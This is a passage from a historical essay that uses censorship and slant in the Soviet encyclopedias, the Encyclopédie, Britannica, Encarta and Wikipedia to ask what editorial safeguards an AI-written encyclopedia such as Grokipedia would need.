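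The second edition's board had 22 members, about two-thirds of them from the natural and applied sciences. Nearly all the members for history and the social sciences also held important party or administrative posts. The editors combined political censorship with professional checking, and Vladimirsky's description of an article's route to publication can be reduced to five steps:

1. The editor for a broad subject area approved the article and sent it out for a second opinion.
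2. The editor of the individual department passed it to other departments whose subjects overlapped.
3. An information department checked dates and events against officially approved reference works.
4. Other staff checked the bibliography and any maps or illustrations.
5. A responsible editor, or the editor-in-chief, signed off each round.

On paper, this is more review than most encyclopedias have managed, and it probably worked for facts like a melting point or the length of a river. The weakness is in the third step, because where the approved reference works were wrong for political reasons, careful checking against them would have removed accurate statements and left the errors in place. Extra reviewers couldn't help much, since they all worked under the same authority.

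Reviewers also added politics to articles on unrelated subjects. Contributors had to cite the Marxist classics even in articles on animal husbandry. Konstantin Derzhavin, a specialist in Spanish literature, submitted an article and was asked to add quotations from those classics and material on Spanish anarchism and the influence of Russian revolutionaries on Spain. Vladimirsky sees little or no connection between these additions and Derzhavin's subject. The bibliographies lacked up-to-date foreign works, which made it harder for readers to find other accounts.

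Benton's interviews with newspaper editors on the same trip suggest why such a system needs few direct orders. His account, which Ruml (1956) circulated as *William Benton's Report on Cultural Activity in the Soviet Union*, describes three Moscow papers that ran the same headline in the same position, with the same picture, on the same day. The head of the Tass news agency called this a coincidence. The editor of the government newspaper *Izvestia* laughed and called it "forced news", but he also said that editors learn with experience how things should be done. Benton thought this last remark explained most of the similarity. In his view, the party picked people who knew what it wanted and only occasionally had to instruct them in detail.

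That was an educated guess. Benton was talking to officials who knew he would publish, usually with other Russians in the room, and he was asking about newspapers. Still, it supports one objection to Grokipedia's ownership, which is that staff who know the owner's opinions may act on them without being told to.

### The Beria pages

Volume 5 of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia's second edition, which went to press in September 1950, carried a portrait of Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, and an admiring article about him. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors arrested Beria and executed him that December. The publisher then sent a letter to owners of the volume.

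According to Time, the instructions recommended that owners use "scissors or a razor blade" to remove pages 21 to 24 and the portrait between pages 22 and 23. New pages came with the instructions. A fuller translation in iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* adds that owners should leave a margin and paste the new pages onto it.

The replacement for Beria's entry had to fill the same space and keep the alphabetical order, so the editors expanded the neighbouring entries. They added material on the Bering Sea, including photographs, and on Friedrich Wilhelm von Bergholz, an obscure eighteenth-century courtier. Vladimirsky points out that the article on the Bering Strait ended up four times as long as the one on the sea.

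People have embellished the story in retelling it. The Los Angeles Times article *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991) says the publisher ordered owners to make the change. The letter only recommends it, though in 1950s Moscow the difference may have felt small. Vladimirsky writes that subscribers had to send the old pages back, and other versions say they destroyed them. The letter, as translated, contains neither instruction. Abraham Brumberg, who edited a US government journal on communism, placed the article in volume 2, apparently by mistake, since *Time* and iBookBinding both quote the letter as naming the fifth volume.

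How often subscribers received such letters is less clear. Some writers claim it was frequent. Vladimirsky describes a general practice, which she connects with the criticism that followed Nikita Khrushchev's speech against Stalin in February 1956. But her only detailed example is Beria, and the library of the University of California, Berkeley, had received his replacement pages by April 1954, almost two years before the speech. The Beria letter is certain and a wider practice is plausible, but showing that the letters were frequent would require several more of them, with their volume and page numbers.

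Brumberg documents a different kind of revision, made before the books left the bindery. Volume 9 of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia*, a shorter companion work, went to press on 28 March 1941. Some copies call Franklin Roosevelt a "spokesman of the American bourgeoisie", and others call him "an outstanding American statesman". Anyone with a copy of each version can check the difference. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, which made Roosevelt a useful friend. Brumberg infers that the planned 90,000 copies were still being printed, and that the binders replaced the old page with a new one. The new page is on browner paper.

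Physical copies exposed both revisions. The second edition had a print run of 300,000, and to change a volume the publisher had to write to the people who owned it, which a website's owner doesn't have to do. Some of the people it wrote to were foreign librarians, who could ignore the advice, keep both versions and tell a journalist. A few copies with Beria still in them survive as collectors' items.

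### How the safeguards failed

The encyclopedia had distinguished scientists in charge, signed articles and a system for collecting outside suggestions, all safeguards that people now recommend for AI encyclopedias.

Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was the first editor-in-chief of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia's second edition. His reputation lent the work authority, but it gave him no power to overrule the party. His brother Nikolai, one of the world's leading plant geneticists, had written about genetics for the first edition. The police arrested Nikolai in 1940, after he had opposed the biologist Trofim Lysenko, and he died in prison in 1943. In 1948, with Stalin's support, Lysenko had standard genetics banned from Soviet science. Sergei therefore took charge of an encyclopedia whose editors could not describe his brother's field honestly.

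A signature should help readers decide whom to trust and whom to blame. The first edition's article on dialectical materialism, the official Soviet philosophy, carried the name of Mark Mitin, a philosopher loyal to Stalin. According to the Soviet historian Roy Medvedev in *Let History Judge*, the real author was Jan Sten, who had once taught Stalin philosophy and later died in the purges. Medvedev relied heavily on survivors' memories, so this is weaker evidence than a manuscript would be. If he was right, readers credited the wrong man, and Sten was in no position to object. Readers of the second edition had less information about how it was produced, because it dropped the lists of departments and left out the year of publication.

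The editors sent draft lists of entries to universities, libraries, museums and party organisations, and asked for written comments. The lists set out which topics would have entries, how long each would be and whether it would have a portrait. By the encyclopedia's own account, more than 50,000 suggestions came in and many led to additions, which may well have filled gaps in botany or engineering. But while a museum curator could propose a missing painter, she had no comparable way to dispute what a finished article said about the party, and no independent body to appeal to if the editors ignored her.

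After Khrushchev's speech, readers wrote to the editors calling for historical justice and a thorough revision, and academic journals joined in. The publisher brought out an extra volume with revised articles and started a yearbook. Entries became more professional, and the compulsory references to Stalin's works disappeared. But these improvements came after the party's leader had changed the line, and according to the first yearbook, some revisions followed decisions of the party's Central Committee.

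What Soviet editors were allowed to print could also shrink again. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* reports that an edition prepared in 1982 left out the mass purges, although the party had denounced them in 1956.

The archives probably make Soviet editors look more obedient than they were, because an editor who quietly kept a bad paragraph out of an article had good reason not to record it. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that party ideologues were still pushing the editors in 1989 to call Lenin "the great leader and teacher of the workers of the whole world", which suggests that the editors were reluctant to do so. But refusing was much less dangerous under Mikhail Gorbachev than it had been in 1937.

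### Why scholars kept using it

Western scholars kept consulting the encyclopedia for information as well as to study propaganda. Macmillan, an American publisher, began issuing a full English translation of the third edition in 1973. Reviewers complained about the index, the cost and the politics. But Theodore Shabad, an American journalist and geographer, found little ideology in its plentiful material on science and technology, and a German correspondent in Moscow called it the best available reference work on the Soviet Union. It covered Soviet towns, rivers, industries and minor scientists that foreign encyclopedias barely mentioned.

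The state had good reasons to leave most subjects to specialists. It needed competent engineers, and an encyclopedia that got metallurgy wrong would have been no use to them. The minister of higher education told Benton that students in technical institutes spent 90 percent of their study time on their specialism and 10 percent on Marxist theory. Most of the encyclopedia's subjects also didn't threaten anybody in power.

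The distortion was worst on subjects in which the party had a stake. JTA's *Soviet Encyclopedia Says Israel Is Dependent on American Imperialism* describes how Benton's office translated major articles and compared them with *Britannica*'s. The Soviet article on Israel blamed Britain and the United States for provoking the 1948 war. Benton was selling a rival encyclopedia, but the quoted claims are clear enough. Scientific subjects could be distorted just as badly once the leadership had taken sides, as genetics was.

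Average accuracy is a poor test of whether an encyclopedia's powerful owner has distorted particular articles. A hundred Soviet encyclopedia articles picked at random might have scored quite well in a fact-check, because most would have been about lakes, chemicals and composers, but the score would have revealed very little about the article on Beria.

### When the state is not the publisher

The Soviet government owned its encyclopedia, but a state can also get the revisions it wants from a private publisher, a research academy or a group of volunteers.

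*Meyers Lexikon* was one of Germany's great commercial encyclopedias. Its publisher, the Bibliographisches Institut in Leipzig, began an eighth edition in 1936, and a Nazi party commission for examining publications supervised its content. Germans nicknamed it the "Brown Meyer", after the colour of the party's uniforms. It was still incomplete when publication stopped in 1942. The party gained a veto over the text, but the firm kept its name and its customers' trust. This may be worse for readers than an openly official encyclopedia, because a familiar title gives them less reason to be suspicious.

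Funding gave the government power over the *Great Russian Encyclopedia*, the Soviet work's successor. Vladimir Putin ordered its creation by decree in 2002. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences edited it, with more than 80 members of the academy on the board, and 36 volumes appeared between 2004 and 2017. The critic Nikolai Podosokorsky thought some articles excellent and others superficial, with reading lists that were "often extremely biased". An online version followed in 2022. Work stopped in June 2024 because the government had ended the funding, and in December the government ordered the organisation to close. The website went offline in July 2026. The government may not have been punishing the editors for anything they wrote, but even a board with so many academicians couldn't keep the encyclopedia going without state money.

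Officials planned to pass the material to Ruwiki, a fork, meaning a separate encyclopedia that starts from a copy of another's text. Vladimir Medeyko, who had led the Russian association of Wikipedia's supporters, launched it in 2023 with articles from the Russian Wikipedia. Mykola Trokhymovych and colleagues compared more than 1.9 million articles from the two sites in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025). They found that most were plain copies, and that Ruwiki's editors had altered others to conform to Russian law. With a fork, a state can leave Wikipedia's volunteers alone and promote the edited copy instead. But the original still exists, so outsiders can compare the two texts and see exactly what has changed.

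Readers inside the country benefit only if they can reach the original. China blocks Wikipedia, so most people there can't easily make the comparison. After the Wikimedia Foundation banned several prominent mainland editors in 2021, volunteers from mainland China created Qiuwen Baike from the Chinese Wikipedia's text and adapted it to Chinese law. Their motives probably included anger at the foundation as well as deference to the state, so Qiuwen Baike isn't a clear example of pure state control. It does show that people who learned to edit on an open encyclopedia can build one that complies with state rules.

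Baidu Baike is the closest of these cases to Grokipedia, since a private technology company owns it. Members of the public write the articles, Baidu reviews their edits before publication, and Chinese law holds the company responsible for what appears. The government doesn't need to appoint the editors, because Baidu could lose its whole business if it displeases the authorities. In January 2026 the company launched BaiduWiki, with AI translations of its articles into other languages. A faithful translation keeps the original's omissions, and a foreign reader is less likely to know which subjects the original had to avoid. Translation used to need people, who might notice an omission and mention it. Baidu could tell an AI system to flag omissions too, if it wanted them flagged.

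### From a state to a company

Editors at an American company may not behave as Soviet editors did. An employee who refused to slant an article on Grokipedia might lose a job and some shares, but could find another job, talk to a reporter or go to court. Musk can't block Wikipedia or make libraries subscribe. Schmidt's colleagues had none of these protections. They acted under threat of death, so judging how much courage editors usually have by what they did would be unfair to them and bad reasoning.

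The parts of the system that worked without terror do carry over. Choosing sympathetic editors, controlling their budget and limiting what they may cite don't require a secret police. Benton's newspaper editors seemed comfortable and sincere, and Baidu's managers presumably worry about their share price. In these cases the pressure worked through people's jobs and business interests, which an owner in a democracy can also use.

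For the accountable-editor view, this suggests that the terms of an editor's appointment matter more than her qualifications. Putting a respected professor's name on an AI-written article would help readers if she could refuse to publish it and keep her position. If the owner could replace her for refusing, she would be lending her reputation to somebody else's decisions, as Sergei Vavilov did, though at less personal risk. A company would have to settle the terms before the first serious disagreement.

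To remove its article on Beria, the Soviet publisher needed editors to write about the Bering Sea, printers to print the new pages, a postal service to deliver them and owners to cut out the old ones, so all of these people learned that something had changed. Far fewer people would learn of a change to the wording of Grok's system prompt.

It may be difficult to bring back independent editors later. In November 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, the encyclopedia's staff no longer had a party line to follow. "We want to tell the truth, but we don't know where it lies anymore," Andrei Zaitsev, the head of the history department, told the *Los Angeles Times*. He couldn't find historians able to write some entries, and the political views of those he did find, which ranged from far left to far right, crept into the text. His department had spent decades checking articles against approved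 answers and had little practice in weighing one honest account against another. A firm that had let a model write and judge everything for ten years might have the same trouble, without an existing history department to build on.

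## Do commercial publishers and expert boards protect the text?

An encyclopedia company has its own reasons to keep the text honest. Its sales depend on its reputation, its customers can buy something else, and the scholars it hires have their own reputations to protect. If those pressures are strong enough, the company needs good editors at most, and no outside control. The French *Encyclopédie* and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* are a fair test of this because both had eminent contributors and made a lot of money.

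### Le Breton's cuts

The *Encyclopédie* began as a business venture. André-François Le Breton, a Paris printer and bookseller, wanted to publish a French version of an English reference work. In 1745 he took on three partners, kept half the shares and did all the printing himself, according to Kafker and Loveland's *André-François Le Breton, initiateur et libraire en chef de l'Encyclopédie* (2016). Two years later the partners hired Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert as editors. By 1754 they were printing more than 4,000 copies of each volume.

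In 1759 the authorities condemned the *Encyclopédie* as subversive and revoked its licence. They ordered the partners to refund 72 livres to each of some 4,000 subscribers, more than 275,000 livres in total. *L'éditeur comme censeur* (Chartier, 2011) recounts how Malesherbes, the official in charge of the book trade, hid the manuscripts in his own house and let the partners print the remaining volumes in France under a false Swiss address. Officially these volumes did not exist, so no royal censor read them, and Le Breton would have to answer for anything that gave offence. Diderot's daughter said Le Breton feared the Bastille more than lightning, and he also stood to lose his half of a very valuable business.

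So Le Breton censored the articles himself. His workers set each article in type and sent proofs to Diderot, who corrected them and wrote "bon à tirer", his permission to print. Le Breton and an associate, Louis-Claude Brullé, then struck out or rewrote whatever worried them in the approved proofs and printed the result.

Most of their changes protected the Church. One entry illustrated a figurative use of "vomit" with the insults the Church Fathers had vomited at one another, and Le Breton changed the Fathers to "authors". He also removed a warning that rulers who forget their people's happiness become tyrants with no legitimate authority. They cut all of Louis de Jaucourt's text on toleration, which equated it with freedom of conscience.

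Diderot had begun to suspect tampering, since he wrote a note on one proof begging nobody to touch the article. In 1764 he asked his publisher, Le Breton, for the entry on Arab philosophy, which he needed for the last volumes, and found it mutilated. He wrote Le Breton a furious letter, accusing him of two years of cowardly deceit and of massacring the work of twenty honest people. The manuscripts were gone, and Diderot refused to ask for the proofs because he thought a man who could betray him like that was capable of anything, but he still finished the work.

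Le Breton had kept the proofs. In 1933 an American collector, Douglas Gordon, bought a set of the *Encyclopédie* that came with an extra volume, which German booksellers had acquired from the Soviet government. It held 284 pages of proofs from 46 articles, with Le Breton's deletions still legible. Selbst's *18th Volume* reports one scholar's count of about 12,800 words altered, inserted or deleted. Gordon and Norman Torrey published the restored passages in 1947, and the University of Chicago later put the proofs online.

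Those pages amount to about 3 percent of the last ten volumes. Forty-six is better read as a minimum, because Diderot also accused Le Breton of disfiguring an article that isn't among the surviving proofs. Selbst thinks the surviving pages may show all the damage, since the page numbering in the printed volumes is mostly regular, but changing a few words need not disturb the numbering.

Le Breton had reason to compromise, since another condemnation might have killed the project, and the volumes he printed were still full of unorthodox ideas. But he did it secretly, on behalf of people who had worked for him without pay, and he suffered little for it. Demand soon pushed the price above the 980 livres that subscribers had paid, and the partners may have made two million livres in profit between them. In 1771 Diderot's friend Friedrich Grimm, who had just made the story known, said he had never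 heard one of the injured authors complain.

Diderot had foreseen part of the problem in an article published in 1755, in which he advised future editors to send a censor the printed sheets rather than the manuscript. The censor's mark at the foot of each sheet would then prove that nobody had added or removed anything since. Diderot had no such evidence of what he himself had approved, because Le Breton held the page proofs that carried his approval. An expert who approves an AI-written article would also lack this evidence if the company kept the only copy of what she had approved.

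### Catholic checkers and the 14th edition

*Britannica* began in Edinburgh in 1768 and passed to American owners in 1901. Sears, Roebuck, the Chicago mail-order firm, bought it in 1920 and later sold it back. Sears then financed the 14th edition and owned *Britannica* again when that edition came out in 1929.

As the new edition was being prepared, the Westminster Catholic Federation, a lay organisation in London, boasted in an annual report that it had examined all the old volumes to "eliminate matter which was objectionable from a Catholic point of view". It withdrew the claim in a notice in *The Times* on 9 August 1929. The federation now said that it had merely offered to check facts about the Church's history, doctrine and theology, and that the editor had accepted. It said it had pointed out some errors but had no influence on the editing.

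In *The Lies And Fallacies Of The Encyclopedia Britanica*, Joseph McCabe, a former priest who had become a campaigner against religion, compared passages from the 11th and 14th editions. The older article on eunuchs called castrated singers "the musical glory and the moral shame of the papal choir". The newer one said only that the Italian practice of castrating boys as singers ended when Leo XIII became pope, and left out the papal choir. The older entry on Saint Alban expressed doubt that he had existed. By McCabe's account, the newer entry left out that doubt and called him the first martyr of Britain.

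McCabe's evidence that the wording changed is stronger than his evidence about who changed it. The editors were shortening articles throughout to make room for new science, and he assumed that the initial X under some entries stood for a Catholic reviser, without showing whose it was. He admitted that he had no proof that the federation was involved in one of his favourite examples, the article on King Arthur.

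The federation's retraction is the stronger evidence, because it confirms that the editor let an interested organisation check the text. It makes sense to ask Catholics what Catholics believe, but they were no more neutral on how popes behaved than the senior Soviet contributors who corrected their own entries. Readers would not have known about the arrangement if the federation had kept quiet.

### Benton, the university and the board of editors

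William Benton, who questioned Soviet editors about their independence in 1955, had by then controlled *Britannica* for twelve years. According to *The Lives of William Benton* (Hyman, 1969), a friendly biography, Benton was a vice-president of the University of Chicago in 1941 when he asked the chairman of Sears whether a mail-order house was a suitable owner for the encyclopedia. The chairman said Sears should never have bought it and offered it to the university as a gift. After a year of argument, the trustees wouldn't risk any money on it, so Benton put up $100,000 of his own.

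The contracts of February 1943 gave the university several powers:

- It owned a third of the company, and Benton owned two-thirds.
- Until July 1944 it could reverse those shares by paying Benton $50,000.
- It nominated three of the nine directors.
- It could withdraw its name from the encyclopedia if standards fell and the company had not restored them within eighteen months of a warning.

This is more than most publishers have conceded to outsiders. But Benton's side could outvote three directors out of nine, and he was still in charge decades after the option to buy him out had expired. Withdrawing the university's name would have embarrassed him badly, but it was far too drastic a response to one slanted article. The university also had royalties at stake. Time's *Rule, Britannica* put the university's earnings from the encyclopedia at about $5.5 million by the 1950s.

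Benton also knew the people in these posts well. Robert Hutchins, the head of the university, had been his boss and was a close ally. Hutchins represented the university on the company's board and chaired the new board of editors that Benton created. Paul Hoffman, another of the university's directors, was running a national business committee with Benton as his deputy.

The board of editors included distinguished professors and, later, the politician Adlai Stevenson and the philosopher Mortimer Adler. Its role was advisory, and it was to meet four times a year with the chief editor, Walter Yust, to discuss policy and major new articles. Yust, a former newspaperman, stayed on under an owner who told him at their first meeting to expect about five hundred editorial ideas a week.

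Benton used his power to improve the work by paying for faculty advisers and for readers at other universities who looked for errors. But he didn't support the most expensive change, a complete rewrite, which scholars consulted by the Rockefeller Foundation and the university wanted in 1941. In 1942 he told Hutchins that he emphatically favoured the existing plan of revising some articles each year, though he predicted that scholars throughout the world would criticise it. The company didn't publish a new edition until 1974, the year after he died.

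A foundation that Benton had set up, with the university as its only beneficiary, then managed the company until 1996. By then the company was in financial trouble, and the Swiss billionaire Jacqui Safra bought it. Throughout these changes, the editors depended on others for their budget, and owners were free to ignore the experts' advice.

### Einbinder's old articles

Harvey Einbinder, a consulting physicist, read in the 1958 printing of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that Galileo had dropped weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a story a scholar had discredited in 1935. Einbinder kept checking the encyclopedia and published *The Myth of the Britannica* in 1964.

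He listed 666 articles in the 1963 printing that had survived in full from editions published between 1875 and 1911. Goggin (1964), reviewing the book for *College and Research Libraries*, cited some of his other examples. The entry on feathers gave quill pens as their main use, the encyclopedia still described camels as storing water in their humps, and Franklin Roosevelt's biography stopped at his first term as president.

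Some of the Victorian essays were by great scholars, so an old article wasn't necessarily a bad one. But it troubled Einbinder that readers couldn't tell which articles were old. The company printed a current year on the title page and sold the set as up to date. According to Kirkus Reviews (1963), one of his proposals was that articles carry dates as well as signatures. That would have cost almost nothing and let any buyer see which ones were fifty years old.

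Einbinder blamed commercial priorities. Contributors got two cents a word, the same as in 1929, so a scholar would have had to write a million words to earn the $20,000 a good salesman could make in a year. The company also had to fit rapidly growing scientific knowledge into a set only three million words longer than in 1929, so editors trimmed old articles to make room and sometimes left them muddled.

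Hutchins answered Einbinder's earlier articles by pointing out that they criticised "only 90 out of Britannica's 42,000 articles". He was right that a list of bad examples can't give an error rate. But Einbinder hadn't checked all 42,000, so the rest could also have had faults, and his book supplied hundreds more cases. As chairman of the board of editors, Hutchins was the person best placed to demand corrections on behalf of readers, yet he was defending the product.

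Reviewers disagreed about how much to blame the company. The Spectator's *Exploding the EB* (1964) accepted that every encyclopedia is out of date by the time it is printed, but objected to the pressure the company's salesmen put on customers. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Einbinder had proved his case, and that the directors should have hired him as a consultant instead of quarrelling with him for years. The reviewer also noted that profits kept rising, and suggested that people wanted an encyclopedia in the house and cared less about whether it was correct than that it was "reassuringly there".

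The company eventually rewrote the encyclopedia. Adler took charge of planning the 15th edition in 1965, the year after Einbinder's book came out, though the timing alone doesn't show that the book was the reason. Wolfe's *Essays, New & Selected* puts the cost at $32 million, an expense that an owner with rising profits would understandably put off.

### Encarta's local facts

Microsoft released the CD-ROM encyclopedia *Encarta* in 1993. The original text came from an American publisher, Funk & Wagnalls, and needed a lot of work before it suited readers outside the United States. Outside firms such as Websters International developed versions in other languages. By 1997 there were British, French, German and Spanish editions, and Microsoft was introducing a Japanese one (Microsoft, 1997).

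Microsoft varied the content of its Encarta encyclopedia between national editions. The American, British and German editions credited Alexander Graham Bell with inventing the telephone in 1876, while the Italian edition favoured Antonio Meucci, an Italian living in New York who had registered a description of a similar device five years earlier. Bill Gates defended the policy in a 1997 newspaper column, arguing that educated people in different countries hold different views of such questions, often with good reason, and that each edition should respect the view of its own readers.

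This has some merit, because an American text contains American assumptions that a British or Japanese editor can remove. Sanger's plan for competing Wikipedia articles relies on a similar idea, but he wants each version labelled and placed beside its rivals. A family in Milan had one set of discs and no sign that families in Manchester were reading something else. Explaining the dispute in every edition would have informed both better, though it might have annoyed customers in both places.

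The firm wanted to please its buyers, so it gave them the account they already believed, without pressure from a censor or an owner with a cause. Readers could still buy two editions and compare them. A company whose model writes articles on request could adjust the account for each reader, leaving no published editions to compare.

### Nature's comparison

By 2005 *Britannica*'s main rival was Wikipedia, which had no professional editors. The journal *Nature* chose science topics covered by both and sent each pair of articles to an expert in the field, without saying which article came from which encyclopedia. It received 42 usable reviews. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misunderstandings of important concepts. They also counted 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four and three per article,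 respectively.

Newspapers reported this as a draw. *Britannica* had about a quarter fewer minor errors, but people had expected a much wider gap between paid experts and anonymous volunteers.

In March 2006 Encyclopædia Britannica published a long rebuttal that called *Nature*'s study "completely without merit" and demanded a retraction. The company said that dozens of the supposed inaccuracies were not inaccuracies, and that *Nature* had taken some of the material from a yearbook and a student edition instead of *Britannica* itself. One reviewer, asked to assess the article on lipids, had received only its 350-word introduction and then complained of omissions.

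*Nature* refused to retract. It replied that its reviewers had not known which text came from which encyclopedia, so any mistakes they made should have affected both equally, and that it had taken the articles from *Britannica*'s own website. The first point answers the complaint about wrongly counted errors well, but not the one about the lipids article. If *Nature* did cut *Britannica*'s articles before sending them out, the reviewers would have blamed *Britannica*'s editors for gaps that *Nature* had made, and the true difference between the two encyclopedias would have been larger than the one *Nature* reported.

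Two later comparisons, both with very small samples, gave mixed results. In 2008 the librarian Lucy Holman Rector checked nine history articles and found 80 percent of Wikipedia's statements accurate, compared with about 95 percent in *Britannica* and two specialist works. In a 2012 pilot study funded by the Wikimedia Foundation, academics compared 22 articles in three languages, and Wikipedia did well against *Britannica* on accuracy and references.

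In 2018, Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared the political slant of nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and *Britannica* articles on American politics by looking for phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favoured. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats than *Britannica* did, but the difference was smaller in articles that volunteers had revised many times. Professional editors thus seem to have had an advantage in history and political balance, and a modest one in science, when Wikipedia was young. None of these studies shows how *Britannica*'s editors would have compared with a current language model.

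### What editors, printing costs and buyers each protected

As at the Soviet encyclopedia, professional editors mostly protected articles that nobody important had an interest in. They had much less success when the proprietor was frightened or didn't want to pay. Famous contributors' names also appeared on relatively few articles. In 2007, about 97 percent of the 65,000 short articles in *Britannica*'s printed set named no contributor, so a reader with a complaint could write only to the company.

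Reprinting was expensive, so old volumes stayed in libraries and living rooms, where readers could check newer editions against them. No publisher had planned this protection, but it let McCabe compare two editions and Einbinder trace an article back to the 1880s. Le Breton destroyed the manuscripts but kept the proofs, and a collector found them 169 years after Diderot gave up hope of seeing them. The expense of reprinting also kept errors in print, such as the claim that camels store water in their humps. A website can correct such an error in a minute, but its readers have no old volumes to compare with the new text.

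Buyers gave *Britannica* some independence from the state, because income from sales meant it didn't need a government budget, unlike the *Great Russian Encyclopedia*. They did much less to protect accuracy. Sears sold nearly half its sets to people earning $2,500 a year or less, who wanted knowledge for themselves and their children but couldn't check 38 million words before signing an instalment plan. They couldn't rely on the salesman either, and in 1976 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered *Britannica*'s publisher to stop deceptive sales practices. Customers can easily tell when an article insults their religion or country, but they may not notice when text has been removed, as Le Breton's subscribers didn't. Commercial pressure therefore favours text that offends few customers, which is sometimes also accurate.

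Grokipedia is free, and xAI doesn't need its readers' money to keep it running. That makes the company less likely to flatter its readers than Microsoft was. But it also means readers can't penalize xAI by refusing to pay, which was the only penalty buyers could impose on Benton.

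## Does open editing prevent a small group from taking over?

Small groups have controlled some Wikipedia articles for years despite open editing, and one controlled a whole language edition for about a decade. Wikipedia is free too, so its readers can't punish a slant by refusing to pay, but they can correct it themselves. This is supposed to stop a small group from keeping an article slanted for long.

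### One false claim, from edit to arbitration

On 25 August 2004 a volunteer using the name Halibutt started an article about a German concentration camp in Warsaw. The camp had existed, but the article also falsely claimed that it had gas chambers in a railway tunnel and that the Germans had killed some 200,000 people there. The following year another volunteer added that most of the victims were non-Jewish Poles. This false account stayed on Wikipedia for fifteen years. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, by the historians Grabowski and Klein (2023), traces both edits through the article's public history.

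During that time, almost anyone could have removed it. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, along with the time of each edit and the account that made it, so undoing, or reverting, an edit takes a couple of clicks. If somebody then restores the claim, the two sides are supposed to stop reverting and argue on the talk page, the article's discussion page. An administrator, a volunteer given extra powers by other volunteers, will usually block anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in a day.

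On the talk page, editors look for consensus, which means an outcome that fits the policies and that most of them can accept. Four rules matter most:

- Neutral point of view gives each opinion space in proportion to its support in reliable sources, so a handful of authors who believed in the tunnel would not earn equal space with most historians of the camp.
- Verifiability means that a reader must be able to find the claim in a published source. The person who wants to keep a disputed claim has to supply that source.
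- The reliable-source rule favours publishers known for checking facts, which for history generally means academic books and journals.
- The conflict-of-interest rule tells people not to edit articles about themselves, their employers or their clients. They should declare the connection and suggest changes on the talk page instead, and paid editors must say who is paying them.

The conflict-of-interest rule would have done little about the Warsaw article, because the rule covers money and personal ties, and an editor with strong patriotic feelings usually has neither to declare.

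If editors can't agree on whether a book is trustworthy, they can ask at the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, where people who haven't worked on the article give their opinions. If the reverting continues, an administrator can protect the page so that only experienced accounts, or only administrators, can change it. This normally freezes whichever version is there at the time. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that can ban people from a topic or the whole site. It judges editors' behavior and avoids deciding what is true.

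An editor called K.e.coffman began working on the false material in May 2019, and another, Icewhiz, replaced the article's entire content that August and September. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported the hoax in October. The wider dispute over Polish wartime history had also reached the Arbitration Committee, which introduced a special rule on sources in 2019 and replaced it in 2023. *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"* (Bri, 2023) quotes the newer rule, under which nobody may restore a non-scholarly source removed from an article on this subject without first getting agreement on the talk page or at the noticeboard. Administrators can enforce the rule by protecting pages, blocking editors or banning them from the topic.

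With that rule in force, one determined sceptic could probably have had the claim about the tunnel removed in a few weeks. But these steps begin only when somebody objects, and few readers know enough about wartime Warsaw to do so.

### The volunteers and the foundation

The Wikimedia Foundation owns Wikipedia's servers and name, raises money, employs engineers and lawyers, and sets the terms of use. In each of the more than 300 language editions, volunteers write the content policies, choose administrators and settle disputes. Some volunteers hold further powers. Bureaucrats appoint administrators and can sometimes remove them. Checkusers can see the network addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch sockpuppets, the extra accounts one person uses to pose as several people. Stewards, elected from across the language editions, can step in where an edition has nobody suitable.

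The foundation doesn't normally decide what articles say, and volunteers can react angrily when it disciplines one of them. In June 2019 it banned an English Wikipedia administrator known as Fram for a year over his conduct, and wouldn't publish the evidence. Other administrators resigned in protest. The Arbitration Committee reviewed the case and lifted the ban that September, but didn't restore Fram's administrator powers. The foundation has since adopted a Universal Code of Conduct. Bri reports that in 2023 the committee described itself as a "high-level decision making body" under that code. Elected volunteers therefore handle many cases that the foundation's staff might otherwise have taken on.

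The committee's members are unpaid and have limited time. According to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee*, a 2017 study found that factors such as nationality and experience mostly didn't affect its decisions, but that shortage of time affected them much more than it affects those of ordinary courts. Shortage of time matters in disputes that require a lot of reading.

### What happens when opponents edit together

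The best evidence that open argument improves articles comes from American politics. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) asked whether articles get better or worse when liberals and conservatives work on them together. The 2017 version used English Wikipedia edits up to December 2016 and covered about 21,000 pages on politics, 162,000 on social issues and 50,000 on science. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2019, with a sample of 205,000 topics according to Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*.

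Shi and colleagues scored each editor from −1 to +1 by comparing how much text the editor had contributed to articles about American liberalism and to articles about American conservatism. They then measured the spread of scores among each article's editors by the variance, which would be 0 if all the editors had the same score and 1 if they split evenly between the two extremes. They measured article quality with software that Wikimedia researchers had developed to sort articles into six grades.

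Politically mixed groups produced better articles in all three subjects. After allowing for length, number of edits, number of editors and editing experience, a one-point rise in the spread multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6 for politics, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science. One point is the difference between complete agreement and the widest possible split. A more realistic rise of 0.1 would increase the odds for politics articles by about a third.

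The talk pages suggest why this happens. The most divided third of groups discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least divided third, but with much more varied wording. They also argued for longer, had fewer abusive outbursts, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. James Evans, one of the researchers, thinks the rules are essential. In the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, he warned that a community without them could become toxic, with shorter conversations and lower quality.

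Well-run articles may also attract people from both camps, so the disagreement isn't necessarily the cause of the quality. The measure of editors' politics is rough. Shi and colleagues surveyed editors to test it, but they compared it with the stated party loyalties of only 28 people and found a correlation of 0.35. The software also graded articles on features of the text, not on whether it was true, so a long, tidy article about a gas chamber that never existed might have scored well.

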